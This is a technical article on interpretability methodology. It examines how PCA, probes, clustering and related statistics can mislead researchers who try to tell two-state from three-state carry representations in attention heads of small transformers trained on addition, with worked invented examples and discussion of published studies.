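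Real outputs also vary for other reasons, and this can hide the third state in the plot. Suppose the output also varies in a third direction, unrelated to the carry, with a variance of 0.15. On random questions this exceeds the undecided state's variance of 0.09, so the plot's second axis shows the unrelated variation. The 9s then form a thin bridge between two large groups and could easily be mistaken for noise. On balanced questions the undecided state has a variance of 0.22, which exceeds 0.15, so the triangle appears. The random sample would be even more misleading if the average for the 9s were at (−1, 1), directly above the average for no carry. Those two groups would nearly coincide on the first axis, and the head would seem to have only two states.

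The problem gets worse for a head that combines columns. After TriAdd merges two columns, the result is undecided only if both sum to 9, which happens in 1% of random questions. In the example, the second axis's share then falls to about 1%.

To balance the sample, the researcher picks a state first and then a random digit pair within it. Each pair that sums to 9 then appears 4.5 times as often as each pair with a different sum. The researcher can also project random questions onto the axes from the balanced sample to see how common each state is in practice.

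Balancing the questions can't help if the third state accounts for little of the variance in the model's activations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that classifies each input in two ways, one simple and one highly non-linear. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before its answers, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the other for only about 5%. The top principal components showed groups for the simple feature alone. One cause was the order of learning, since features that a network learns first tend to account for more variance. Features that are common in the training data also tend to account for more. Both effects may well reduce the variance due to an undecided carry, which is rarer than a decided one and isn't needed to answer most questions, though Lampinen and colleagues did not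 study carries.

Kruthoff looked beyond the first two components and found that in some cases neither of them showed whether a position needed a carried 1, while a later component did. Plotting more than two components is therefore worthwhile, but it raises the chance of finding a pattern by luck, because ten components give 45 possible pairs of axes.

### Regular curves from random data

PCA can also produce a smooth, meaningful-looking curve from data with no pattern at all. This happens with sequences in which each point equals the previous one plus a random step, known as random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that for a long walk in very many dimensions, the explained variance ratio of component *k* is

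$$\text{EVR}_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

When PCA is applied to a high-dimensional random walk, the first component holds 61% of the variance and the second 15%. At step *t* of *n*, the position along component *k* is proportional to $\cos(\pi k t / n)$. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, the first two components together trace a parabola. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a thousand steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the result closely matched the predicted curves.

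A transformer's residual stream is a running total, so its path from layer to layer can resemble a random walk. *the purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes plots of such paths that people had read as two behaviours, one growing steadily with depth and the other peaking in the middle layers, although a random walk produces the same picture. Plots of a model's progress during training can mislead in the same way, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) treats a trend in its own plots as meaningful only because a separate measure of the model's errors follows it. A commenter on the LessWrong post warned against dismissing every such curve, since the turning points sometimes match real stages of development.

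Separate addition questions have no natural order, so a plot with one dot per question mostly avoids this problem. It can return if the researcher averages the outputs for each digit sum and follows the averages from 0 to 18. Dyer and Kording summarise work by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn showing that smoothly varying signals also produce wave-like components. If a head's output changed smoothly with the digit sum along a curved path, the first two components could form an arch, with 0 at one end, 18 at the other and 9 at the top. The three states in the worked example form the same shape, so an arch with the 9s at its peak is weak evidence for three states unless there are clear gaps on either side of the 9s.

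Another commenter on the post suggested a permutation test, which compares the real components with those from shuffled data. *Theory and evidence of amplitude control by frequency detuning*, a study of simulated neurons, used one with 10,000 shuffles to check its explained variance ratios. For head outputs, the researcher would shuffle each coordinate separately among the questions, which keeps its variance but breaks its links to the other coordinates. A real ratio well above the shuffled ones shows that the coordinates vary together. Two groups, three groups and a gradient would all give this result. So would a random walk, because its large first component comes from its order, which shuffling destroys. To rule out a random walk, the researcher has to compare the data with simulated ones.

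### Other ways to separate the states

PCA finds its axes without using the hypothesised states, so it suits a first look at the data, which is how Anthropic's HeadVis uses it. Some other methods use the state labels to set the axes, and others search for groups without reducing the data to two dimensions.

| Method | Uses state labels? | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
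| PCA | No | The largest differences between outputs form groups | What lies in the directions it drops |
| Difference of means | Yes | The average output differs between states | Whether there are gaps between states |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes | Some direction separates the states well compared with their spread | Whether the separation is large enough to matter |
| Linear probe | Yes | A simple classifier can recover the state | Whether the output is discrete or graded |
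| Clustering in the full space | No | Groups exist before any projection | How many groups there are, if the researcher sets the number |

None of these methods can show that the model uses the state.

For a difference of means, the researcher averages the head's outputs for each state. Two averages define a line and three define a plane, and projecting onto that plane preserves the distances between the averages. A rare state is as visible as a common one if there are enough examples to average, which solves the sampling problem in the worked example.

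However, even random labels will produce some difference between the averages. If the outputs are pure noise with the same variance in 128 directions, and a researcher randomly assigns ten questions to each of two "states", the two sets of dots will be about five standard deviations apart along the line between their averages. With a thousand questions per state, the false gap shrinks to about half a standard deviation. It disappears if the researcher computes the averages on some questions and plots different ones.

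The held-out questions must also use different digit pairs from the rest. If a head's output depends only on the pair in one column, a random split puts nearly identical outputs in both sets. The researcher should instead hold out whole pairs, keeping reversed pairs such as 3 + 6 and 6 + 3 together. That leaves only five independent examples of pairs that sum to 9, so one wrong prediction among them has a large effect on the measured accuracy for that sum.

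Linear discriminant analysis takes the spread within each state into account. It looks for the direction *w* that maximises

$$J(w) = \frac{w^{\top} B\, w}{w^{\top} W\, w}$$

where *B* is the covariance of the state averages and *W* is the covariance of the outputs around their own state's average. Suppose two states differ by 1 along one direction, where each has a spread of 1, and by 0.1 along another, where each has a spread of 0.01. PCA favours the first direction and discriminant analysis favours the second. This makes discriminant analysis good at finding a weak but reliable signal of the kind that Lampinen and colleagues describe. It also rescales the picture, so a wide gap in the plot may be a tiny difference in the vector that later layers receive. With few questions and many directions, it can separate random labels even more easily than a difference of means can.

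A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the state from weighted sums of the output's coordinates. It is a useful addition to PCA because it can detect differences that don't appear in the plots. In Lee's study, the plots showed no clean groups for coherent, contradictory and paradoxical statements, but a probe could distinguish coherent statements from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. Lee kept all versions of a statement on the same side of the split between training and test data. Lee also tested whether the result could be due to chance by shuffling the labels within each set of related statements 1,999 times, which gave a p-value of 0.0175 after correction for the 35 depths tested. A probe based only on the number of tokens reached 0.54. These are good controls, but the probe may have detected some other difference between the two kinds of sentence,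 because every coherent statement was a control version that Lee had written to contrast with a problematic one.

For the carry, a useful control is to give each digit pair a random label, again with 45, ten and 45 pairs per label. A probe that learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones is memorising pairs. On random questions, a probe that never predicts "undecided" can be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for the three states, is then only 67%. Even a perfect score wouldn't establish that there are three discrete states, because a three-way linear classifier can divide a steady gradient into three ranges.

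Clustering requires neither labels nor projections. K-means, a common method, divides the outputs into *k* groups to minimize the total squared distance from each point to its group's average. If the groups match the ST values, that is good evidence, because k-means doesn't use those values. But k-means always returns the number of groups the researcher requests, and they may not be the right ones. In the worked example, suppose every state also has a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 0.8 along an unrelated direction. On random questions, splitting one of the large groups in half reduces the total squared distance more than separating the 9s, so k-means would miss the undecided state, but on balanced questions separating the 9s reduces it more. If the unrelated spread comes from digits in other columns, the researcher can also remove much of it by averaging the outputs for each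 digit pair before clustering.

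## How attention separates digit pairs into groups

Each input to a first-layer head describes a single digit, so any groups in the head's plot must come from how the head combines the digits. If its attention weights are the same for every question, the result can't be a carry.

### Why fixed attention weights cannot give a carry

Take a first-layer head that attends only to the two digits of one column, $D$ and $D'$, with the same weights on every question. Its output is the sum of one term per digit:

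$$h(D, D') = f(D) + g(D')$$

where $f$ depends only on the first digit and $g$ only on the second. Layer normalisation doesn't change this, because it rescales each position separately before the head reads it.

Now compare four questions. The outputs for 5 + 5 and 4 + 4 have the same total as the outputs for 5 + 4 and 4 + 5, since both totals contain the same four terms:

$$h(5,5) + h(4,4) = f(5) + g(5) + f(4) + g(4) = h(5,4) + h(4,5)$$

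A carry indicator would have to be 1 for 5 + 5 and 0 for the other three. The left side would then be 1 and the right side 0, which is impossible.

The argument also applies to vectors. Suppose the head sends every pair without a carry to a point $n$ and every pair with one to a point $c$. The equation becomes $c + n = n + n$, so $c = n$ and the two states coincide. With a third point $u$ for sums of 9, the same four questions give $c + n = 2u$, which is still possible. But the outputs for 5 + 5 and 3 + 4 must also have the same total as those for 5 + 4 and 3 + 5, so $c + n = u + n$ and $c = u$. The previous equation then gives $n = u$, so all three points coincide.

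With fixed weights, even two loose groups can only be separated by a gap that is small compared with their widths. Suppose that along some direction, every pair with a carry lies at least a distance $\delta$ beyond every pair without one. Since 1 + 9 produces a carry and 0 + 9 doesn't, $f(1)$ must exceed $f(0)$ by at least $\delta$ along that direction. Comparing 2 + 8 with 1 + 8 gives the same result for $f(2)$ and $f(1)$, and so on up to $f(9)$, which must exceed $f(0)$ by at least $9\delta$. The no-carry group contains both 0 + 0 and 9 + 0, so it is at least nine times as wide as the gap. The carry group, which contains 1 + 9 and 9 + 9, is at least eight times as wide. These limits apply to every projection, because a projection of a sum is still a sum. A plain digit sum, which rises in equal steps from 0 to 18, reaches them exactly.

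### Reading the plot of a head alone

Colouring the points in two colours can make a gradient from a head with fixed attention weights look like two states, but such a head can't produce a gap that is wide compared with the groups. If a first-layer plot shows such a gap, the attention weights should change with the digits. If they don't, something is wrong with the plot or the choice of questions.

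The position of the 9s can also show that the attention weights aren't fixed. The ten pairs that sum to 9 contain each first digit and each second digit exactly once. With fixed weights, their average output therefore equals the average over all hundred pairs, which is exactly halfway between the averages of the other two groups. A triangle with the 9s off to one side rules out fixed weights. A head with changing weights can also put the 9s in the middle, so finding them there doesn't show that the weights are fixed.

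A more general test is to average the head's outputs for each digit pair and fit the best sum of the form $f(D) + g(D')$. The fit is perfect for a head with fixed attention weights. It leaves a third of the variance unexplained for a two-valued carry, and about 27% for a three-valued carry in which pairs summing to 9 sit halfway between the other two values. It explains none of the variance in a signal that only marks pairs summing to exactly 9.

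Fixed weights can also produce clear groups that have nothing to do with a carry. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers, in which each first-layer head attends mostly to one pair of digits. If a head puts a share $\alpha$ of its attention on one digit and the rest on the other, its possible outputs form a Minkowski sum, the set made by adding every point of one set to every point of another. Their three-dimensional PCA plots show nested clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and each cluster contains a smaller copy of the same pattern for the second digit. The two digits contribute to the variance in proportion to $\alpha^2$ and $(1-\alpha)^2$, so at $\alpha = 0.75$ the first digit contributes nine times as much, and the plot shows separate groups even though the head has only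 copied two digits.

Even three groups can arise this way. Suppose the digit vectors differ mainly between even and odd digits, a split that Bai and colleagues found along the first component of their model's final layer. A head that weighted both digits equally would then separate the hundred pairs into a group of 25 with two even digits, a group of 25 with two odd digits and a group of 50 with one of each. Counting the groups would not reveal the mistake, but colouring the points by ST would.

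A head with fixed attention weights may also combine digits from two columns. If it gave the tens digits ten times the weight of the units digits, its output could track ten times the tens sum plus the units sum. A single threshold at 100 would then give the resolved carry out of the tens, with no "undecided" value. In 47 + 53, the tens contribute 90 and the units 10, which exactly reaches the threshold. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports a small model for four-digit addition that attends most to the relevant digits and somewhat less to the preceding ones. This pattern is compatible with the scheme but far from enough to show that the model uses it, since the weights would have to differ by a factor of ten.

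### Two ways to make the groups sharp

The first way is for the attention weights to depend on the digits. At position 9 of 12345+67890=, the head's query can contain the second tens digit, and the key at position 3 can contain the first. The attention score can therefore depend on both. Suppose the head attends only to these two positions and gives position 3 the weight

$$a = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(D + D' - t)}}$$

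where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how steep the change is. Suppose also that the value vectors depend only on the position, not on the digit there. The output then moves between two fixed points as $a$ goes from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 9.5 and $k = 10$, the head has two states. With a threshold of 9 and $k = 5$, it has three.

| Digit sum | Fixed weights | Changing weights, threshold 9.5 | Changing weights, threshold 9 |
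|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 17 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*(Invented heads. Each number is the output's position between its two extremes, from 0 to 1.)*

In the second way, the head passes on a digit sum $s$ and the MLP sharpens it into a few distinct values. Many MLPs use the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Two ReLU units are enough to compute a carry, since $\text{ReLU}(s-9) - \text{ReLU}(s-10)$ is 0 for sums up to 9 and 1 from 10 upwards. Changing the 9 in this formula to an 8 gives three values, which are 0 for sums up to 8, 1 at 9, and 2 from 10 upwards. In this case, a plot of the head's output would show a gradient, and a researcher who looked only at the head would miss the discrete carry that appears in the MLP.

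Modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock face, provides some evidence about which way trained models favour. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. The networks usually arranged the numbers on circles. With constant attention, the model could only average two points on a circle and leave the rest to the MLP, a method they called "Pizza". They argued that a model with ordinary attention used a "Clock" method, in which attention weights that change with the input let it multiply the inputs and so add the two angles.

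Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined one published model of each kind. The Clock method should place the points on the edge of a circle, while adding two vectors should fill a disc. They ran PCA on the inputs to groups of MLP neurons and found a disc in both models, with two components explaining more than 99% of the variance. So the MLP received something close to a plain sum, even where the attention weights could vary. Modular addition has no carry, and these were MLP inputs rather than the outputs of single heads, but the result is still a good reason to expect heads in addition models to be roughly additive unless their weights show otherwise.

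The derivation also helps explain why the five-digit model needs both P9.L0.H1 and the MLP at the same position for the tens column's ST, as Quirke and colleagues found by ablation. They ran PCA only on the head, but credited the calculation to the two nodes together. The MLP may well do much of the sharpening. The derivation is harder to reconcile with the one-layer model, where Quirke and Barez proposed that the MLP looks up combinations of two-valued, three-valued and ten-valued head outputs. All of that model's heads are in the first layer, so unless their attention weights change with the digits, the MLP receives sums of digit vectors and has to compute the states itself.

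### Kruthoff's three-digit models

Kruthoff, working separately from Quirke and colleagues, followed the groups through a whole model, block by block. His main two-layer models have two heads per layer and add three-digit numbers whose sum is below 1000. Every position can attend to every other. The question ends with three equals signs, and the model produces one answer digit at each. He trained six of these models from different random starting points on 30% of the 500,500 possible questions, and all six reached perfect accuracy.

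In the first layer, attention links the two digits of each column. At a position that already holds one digit, the heads mostly copy in the other, and the two digits are added when the model adds the heads' output to the residual stream. When Kruthoff left the existing contents of the residual stream out of this step, average accuracy fell to 13%. A plot of a single one of these heads might therefore show only the digit it copied. His plots appear to use the residual stream after each block, so they don't isolate single heads.

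He ran PCA on 20,000 random questions after each attention and MLP block. After the first attention block, the leading axis separated column sums below 10 from sums of 10 or more. After the first MLP, these groups were tighter, and in the tens and units columns the second axis separated sums of 9 from the rest. This order fits the derivation, because adding two digit vectors can place carries towards one end of an axis, but an axis that marks only sums of 9 requires either weights that vary or an MLP.

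The separate group of digit pairs that sum to 9 is weaker evidence for an "undecided" state than it seems, because it also appears in the units column, where a sum of 9 is never undecided. The training questions also contain few cascades. With three digits and sums below 1000, a carry can pass through only the tens column.

In the second layer, attention brings in information from the column to the right. At the hundreds and tens digits of the answer, the points then separate by whether the digit needs a carried 1. After the final MLP, the points group by answer digit instead. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* describes a similar change in a six-block multiplication model. After the fourth block, points for one column lie around a ring in order of the incoming carry, and after the last block they group by output digit. A researcher who records only the final layer could miss the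 carry.

### Removing the "decision" head

One second-layer head always mattered more than the other, and Kruthoff called it the decision head. He replaced its output with zeros and, in a separate test, the output of the final MLP. The table gives the average share of answer digits that the six models still got right in each test.

| Questions | Answer digit | Needs a carried 1? | Decision head removed | Final MLP removed |
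|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carries | Hundreds | No | 52% | 90% |
| No carries | Tens | No | 31% | 95% |
| Carry from tens only | Hundreds | Yes | 100% | 14% |
| Carry from tens only | Tens | No | 49% | 99% |
| Carry from units only | Hundreds | No | 58% | 89% |
| Carry from units only | Tens | Yes | 100% | 10% |
| Carry from units through a 9 | Hundreds | Yes | 100% | 12% |
| Carry from units through a 9 | Tens | Yes | 100% | 0% |

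Almost every wrong digit was off by one. Without the decision head, the models added a 1 everywhere it belonged, but often in other places too. Without the final MLP, they usually left out the carried 1 but otherwise did well. These results are Kruthoff's main evidence that attention determines where a 1 belongs and the MLP adds it.

The results for the MLP are very clear, but those for the head need more careful interpretation because accuracy in the uncertain cases varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about 0.38. An average of 52% could therefore come from some models that were mostly right and others that were mostly wrong. The direction of the errors may also depend on replacing the output with zeros. If a vector of zeros lies nearer the "carry" group, the model will tend to add a 1, and replacing the output with its average instead might give different errors.

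The plots changed along with the model's behaviour. Removing the decision head mixed the groups. At the tens digit, for instance, questions where only the tens carried overlapped with questions where the units also carried, although only the second kind needs a carried 1 there. Removing the other head rearranged the plot but left the groups separate. This is much stronger evidence than a plot alone that the visible groups are linked to the model's answers. It doesn't establish that the groups are interchangeable states, which requires swapping outputs instead of deleting them.

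In one of the models where the carry lay on a later component, the first two components at the tens digit formed a pentagon with a pair of digits at each corner (0 and 5, 1 and 6, and so on). The third component showed whether the digit needed a carried 1, and also separated digits below 5 from the rest. A standard two-dimensional plot of that model, coloured by answer digit, would have shown the five groups but not the two values of the carry.

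### How far the pattern holds

Kruthoff found the same sequence in the other five runs and in a four-digit model. It also appeared in a model that reads from left to right, as language models do, though the groups after the second attention block were less clear. One-layer models never grouped questions by whether a digit needed a carried 1, which fits their failure to reach perfect accuracy.

The heads responsible were less consistent. One model trained on only 10% of the questions moved information between columns in its first layer, and its second attention block didn't separate the questions that needed a carried 1. In three-layer models, removing any single head from the last two layers had no significant effect. In some runs, the off-by-one errors returned only when Kruthoff removed all the second layer's attention and one head from the third. A search for a single head responsible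 for carrying would have failed in those models, even though their plots still showed the groups.

### Attention to the carry only when needed

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the attention pattern itself changes with the carry. They trained two four-layer models, each with one head per layer, on two-digit addition. One was an ordinary transformer. In the other, every link between two positions had a gate that was open or closed. The query and key set the probability that the gate was open, and training penalised open gates.

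Both models gave correct sums in the examples shown, but the ordinary one spread its attention widely. In the sparse model, each answer digit attended to the matching question digits in the first layer, and to the carry in the second layer only if there was one to add. A closed gate sets the attention weight to zero, so a head that works this way would produce two groups of outputs, one for an open gate and one for a closed gate. The gate depends on queries and keys, however, so the information that decides whether it opens must already be present when the second layer begins, and the head would be acting on a carry state computed earlier in the model.

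The evidence consists of attention patterns for a few questions, without PCA or ablation, and the penalty pushed the model towards a tidy solution. Qiu and colleagues introduced a milder bias in their one-layer study by choosing the number of heads that separated the subtasks most clearly. That choice made them more likely to find different heads for adding digits and for using a carry, as they did. Draye and colleagues also compared ordinary and sparse versions of GPT-2 on two language tasks, and only about 40–50% of the most important heads were the same. An ordinary addition model may therefore handle the carry quite differently from the sparse one.

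## Telling two states from three in a projection

The case for a three-valued carry rests partly on people looking at plots and counting groups. Groups are easy to count when they are tight and far apart. The middle group is harder to identify because it contains only ten of the hundred digit pairs. Quirke and colleagues could not decide whether it was present for two heads in their five-digit model.

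### The published plots

For that model, Quirke and colleagues list seven heads whose outputs form three groups. They report that four of these heads each record the ST of a single column. P8.L0.H1 covers the hundreds, P9.L0.H1 the tens and P11.L0.H2 the leftmost column. P14.L0.H1 covers the tens again, just before the model writes the hundreds digit. The other three heads (P11.L0.H1, P12.L0.H1 and P13.L0.H1) seem to combine several columns.

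The two unclear heads are P10.L0.H1 and P15.L0.H1. In the pseudocode that Quirke and colleagues wrote for the model, the calculation at position 10 has three states and the one at position 15 has two. They add that, with small changes, the pseudocode would also work with two states at position 10 and three at position 15.

Later versions of the paper differ on these plots. The February 2025 version has a separate figure, apparently for these two heads, with dots in three colours for the three ST values. Its caption reports a strong match between colours and positions, "but the PCA data has 2 states". The 2026 version keeps the remark that the two heads could be read either way, but it includes only plots with three groups, and a caption says the three-way separation is always present. The remark and the caption can both be true only if "always" refers to the heads in the figure. That may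 well be the case, since the search program looked for three groups when it chose its candidates.

A simpler explanation, which Quirke and colleagues don't give, is that both unclear heads read the units digits, where two states are enough and a third does no harm. If so, heads for the units should show two groups in some trained models and three in others, while heads for higher columns should show three much more consistently. Anyone could test this by counting the groups in the trained models, which are public.

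### An invented head

The tests below all use the same invented data. Suppose a researcher asks 300 questions about the tens column, 100 for each ST value, choosing evenly among the digit pairs with that value. Along some axis, the head's average output is 0 for every sum up to 8, 0.5 for 9 and 1 for every sum of 10 or more. The digits in other columns add a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 0.12. This head has three states by construction, so a good test should find them.

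For comparison, a second invented head has the same spread, but its output rises in equal steps as the sum goes from 0 to 18. The output is scaled so that it again averages 0 on "no carry" questions and 1 on "carry" questions.

### Where the 9s lie

The simplest test uses three averages. Let $m_0$, $m_U$ and $m_1$ be the head's average output vectors for no carry, undecided and carry. Then

$$t = \frac{(m_U - m_0)\cdot(m_1 - m_0)}{|m_1 - m_0|^2}$$

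gives the position of the 9s along the line from "no carry" (0) to "carry" (1). Their distance off the line, as a share of the line's length, is

$$r = \frac{|m_U - m_0 - t\,(m_1 - m_0)|}{|m_1 - m_0|}$$

It is best to compute both from the full vectors, since a two-dimensional plot may drop the direction in which the 9s stand apart.

| What the head encodes | *t* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| SC | 0 | 0 |
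| "Sum is 9 or more" | 1 | 0 |
| SS ("sum is exactly 9") | undefined, because $m_0 = m_1$ | undefined |
| ST | any, if the 9s stay clear of both groups | any |
| Evenly graded digit sum | 0.5 | 0 |
| SV, with random lower digits | 0.45 to 0.5 | 0 |

The invented three-state head gives *t* = 0.5 and *r* = 0, and unfortunately the graded head does too. Over the 45 pairs that sum to 8 or less, the average sum is 240/45, or 5.33. By symmetry, the average for the carrying pairs is 12.67. So

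$$t = \frac{9 - 5.33}{12.67 - 5.33} = 0.5$$

The steps don't need to be equal. Any first-layer head that reads only the two digits with fixed attention weights puts the average of the 9s exactly halfway. A value of 0.5 on the line is therefore the least informative result this test can give, and a plot of three evenly spaced class averages is not evidence of three states.

The last row of the table shows a different way to go wrong. A head that holds the resolved carry has only two states, but a sum of 9 in the tens lands in the "carry" group whenever the units carry, which happens for 45% of random digit pairs. The average of the 9s therefore lies near the middle and can look like a third state, even though there may be no dots there. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) checked for this mistake in *Spokes, not a Ring*, a study of how language models represent the days of the week. The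 seven days form a circle in the model's internal vectors, and the study tested whether a sentence such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" produces a vector between two days. Where the vectors formed separate clusters, the researchers examined each cluster separately. The vectors stayed close to the direction of one day or the other and moved towards the circle's centre as the sentence became less certain. An overall average would have suggested a position between the days, where few of the vectors lay.

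If the 9s lie clearly off the line, neither a single graded quantity on a straight axis nor fixed attention weights can explain it. Kruthoff found a separate group of 9s like this after the first MLP, but his explanation doesn't involve an undecided carry. Without an incoming carry, a column shows a 3 if its digits sum to 3 or 13, but it shows a 9 only if they sum to 9. So 9 is the only digit that never comes with an outgoing carry, and a model might treat it as special for that reason alone.

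Noise can also push the 9s off the line. If the spread of 0.12 were present in each of 128 directions, averages over 100 questions would give an *r* of about 0.17 even with no real displacement. To correct for this, the researcher can split the questions in half, compute the off-line vector in each half, and take the dot product of the two vectors, which is zero on average if there is only noise.

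### A curve through all nineteen sums

Class averages mislead because they pool nine different sums. The remedy is to average the output separately for each sum from 0 to 18 and measure each average's position along the same line from $m_0$ to $m_1$.

| Digit sum | Two-state (SC) | Three-state (invented head) | Graded (rival) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.73 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
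| 9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 |

A two-state carry jumps once, between sums of 9 and 10. The three-state head jumps between 8 and 9 and again between 9 and 10, and is flat elsewhere. The graded head climbs by 0.14 at every step. The share of the total rise from 0 to 18 that happens between 8 and 10 is 100% for both discrete codes and 11% for the graded one. This difference is clear with 300 questions, since the average for a sum of 8 comes from about 20 questions and has a standard error of 0.03.

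Neuroscientists call such a plot a tuning curve. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, drew tuning curves for components of language models that respond to ordered quantities such as the nesting depth of brackets. Their results also show that a tuning curve can reveal structure that PCA on averages doesn't. When they averaged the internal vectors for each depth and ran PCA on the averages, one axis held more than 90% of the variance in the middle and later layers. Much of that variance may come from a single gap between no brackets and some brackets, rather than a steady scale from shallow to deep. In the layer of Gemma-2-2B for which they compared the averages directly, depth 0 pointed in a direction of its own and depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. Bassi and Tomar also warn that averages on a line are compatible with several separate clusters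 among the individual vectors.

The same warning applies to digit sums. If each digit pair switched from low to high at a slightly different threshold, the average over pairs would rise smoothly even though every pair was in one of two states. So the plot should also show the individual dots above each sum. Sums of 0 and 18 each come from only one digit pair, so a strange value there may be due to the pair rather than the sum. The researcher should ask the same number of questions for each sum in this test.

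A single axis can hide a jump if the output moves along a curved path or the 9s form a triangle with the other groups. The distances between the average outputs for neighbouring sums, $|\bar h_{s+1} - \bar h_s|$, show jumps in any direction.

The spread from other columns can be large enough to blur the clusters together, and Gupta and colleagues have a good way of reducing it. In ordinary web text, the vectors for one weekday had a scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. They took each passage, substituted each of the other six days in turn, and subtracted the average of the seven vectors. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven clean clusters appeared, because most of the scatter had come from a shift that affected all seven days equally. For addition, the researcher would hold the other columns fixed, run one question for each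 of the 19 sums, subtract the average, and repeat with different digits in the other columns.

Real curves may fall between the pure types. An S-shaped curve centred on 9 could go from 0.27 at a sum of 8 to 0.73 at a sum of 10, which is 46% of its total rise. No natural boundary separates "graded" from "three-state" curves, so the curve is more useful to a reader than the label. It also matters which sums go in which class. An early version of the paper by Quirke and colleagues gives the lowest ST class as sums below 8, leaving 8 with no class. This is probably a misprint, but 8 is one of the sums needed to tell two states from three.

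### Classifiers on unseen digit pairs

Another approach is to train two linear classifiers, one to tell undecided columns from "no carry" columns and one to tell undecided columns from "carry" columns. If the head encodes SC, the first should do no better than guessing and the second should be nearly perfect. If it encodes "sum is 9 or more", the results should be reversed, and if it encodes three states, both classifiers should succeed.

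Published carry probes usually distinguish only carry from no carry. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of a large language model, trained probes to detect a carry in three-digit sums and found accuracy close to 100% by layer 19. The probes in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) use the same two classes. A two-way probe has to put the 9s in one class or the other, so it could score 100% whether the head has two states, three states or a gradient.

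On the invented three-state head, a cut-off at 0.25 separates undecided from "no carry" with 98% accuracy, and the other classifier does equally well. The graded head scores about 88%. That sounds like a success too, because most "no carry" sums are far below 9 and easy to recognise. Comparing neighbouring sums is much more revealing:

| Comparison | Three-state head | Graded head |
|---|---|---|
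| 9 against 8 | 98% | 72% |
| 8 against 7 | 50% (guessing) | 72% |

The bottom row matters most because a head with three states does not need to distinguish 8 from 7, so a classifier that can tell them apart is using something besides ST.

The researcher needs to test the classifiers on digit pairs that were not in the training data. Bassi and Tomar's probes for bracket depth, for example, scored at least 99% on their training examples but only 53–57% on new ones. They suspect that the probes had learned which bracket characters tend to occur at which depths. For addition, the researcher can leave each of the five combinations that sum to 9 out of training in turn, along with some pairs from the other classes.

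Even this precaution doesn't exclude a head that has only copied both digits. A linear classifier can weight each digit by its value, add the results, and set a cut-off at any sum. Because every digit appears in the training data, the classifier works on new pairs and perfectly separates undecided columns from both other kinds. It also perfectly separates sums of 8 from sums of 7, so the researcher could detect the copying by testing for that.

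### Letting an algorithm count the groups

The tests so far require knowing the digit sums. Statistical methods can estimate the number of groups from the dots alone, but they are less reliable than their precise-looking outputs suggest.

A mixture model treats the dots as samples from several bell curves and finds the curves that fit best. Since an extra curve always improves the fit, researchers compare models using the Bayesian information criterion,

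$$\text{BIC} = p \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where *p* is the number of adjustable parameters, *n* the number of dots and *L* the likelihood of the data under the model. Lower is better. On one axis, two bell curves need five parameters and three need eight, so the third curve costs 3 ln 300, or about 17 points. For the invented head, it improves the fit by much more than this, and the three-curve model ends up roughly 50 points ahead. Statisticians usually consider a lead of 10 strong.

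The lead is weaker evidence if the assumptions fail. A single group with a flat or lopsided shape may need two bell curves. BIC also treats repeated dots as new evidence, which inflates the lead if the output depends only on one digit pair. Balancing the questions helps PCA, but it also means that a third of them have a sum of exactly 9. Even a graded head will then have a crowded spot in the middle, and the mixture model may fit a separate curve to it.

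*Probing the Latent World* (2026) converts a network's internal vectors into discrete symbols and warns that the conversion may have imposed boundaries on smooth data. It proposes checking for this by fitting mixture models or density curves to the vectors before any conversion. This check is also sensible for carries, as long as the researcher compares the result with what a graded head would give on the same questions.

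Silhouette scores measure how well a proposed grouping suits the data. For each dot, let *a* be its average distance to the other dots in its group and *b* its average distance to those in the nearest other group. The score is $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, which is close to 1 for tight, distant groups, and the researcher picks the number of groups with the highest average. With k-means clustering, the invented head gives approximately these averages:

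| Questions (no carry, undecided, carry) | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100, 100 | 0.60 | **0.69** |
| 135, 30, 135 | **0.78** | 0.71 |

In the second row, which has the proportions of random questions, the score is highest for two groups, although the head is the same and has three states by construction. This happens because k-means splits the 9s evenly between the two groups, but there are too few 9s to lower the average much. A silhouette score also can't compare two groups with one, so it can't show that the data form a single continuous band.

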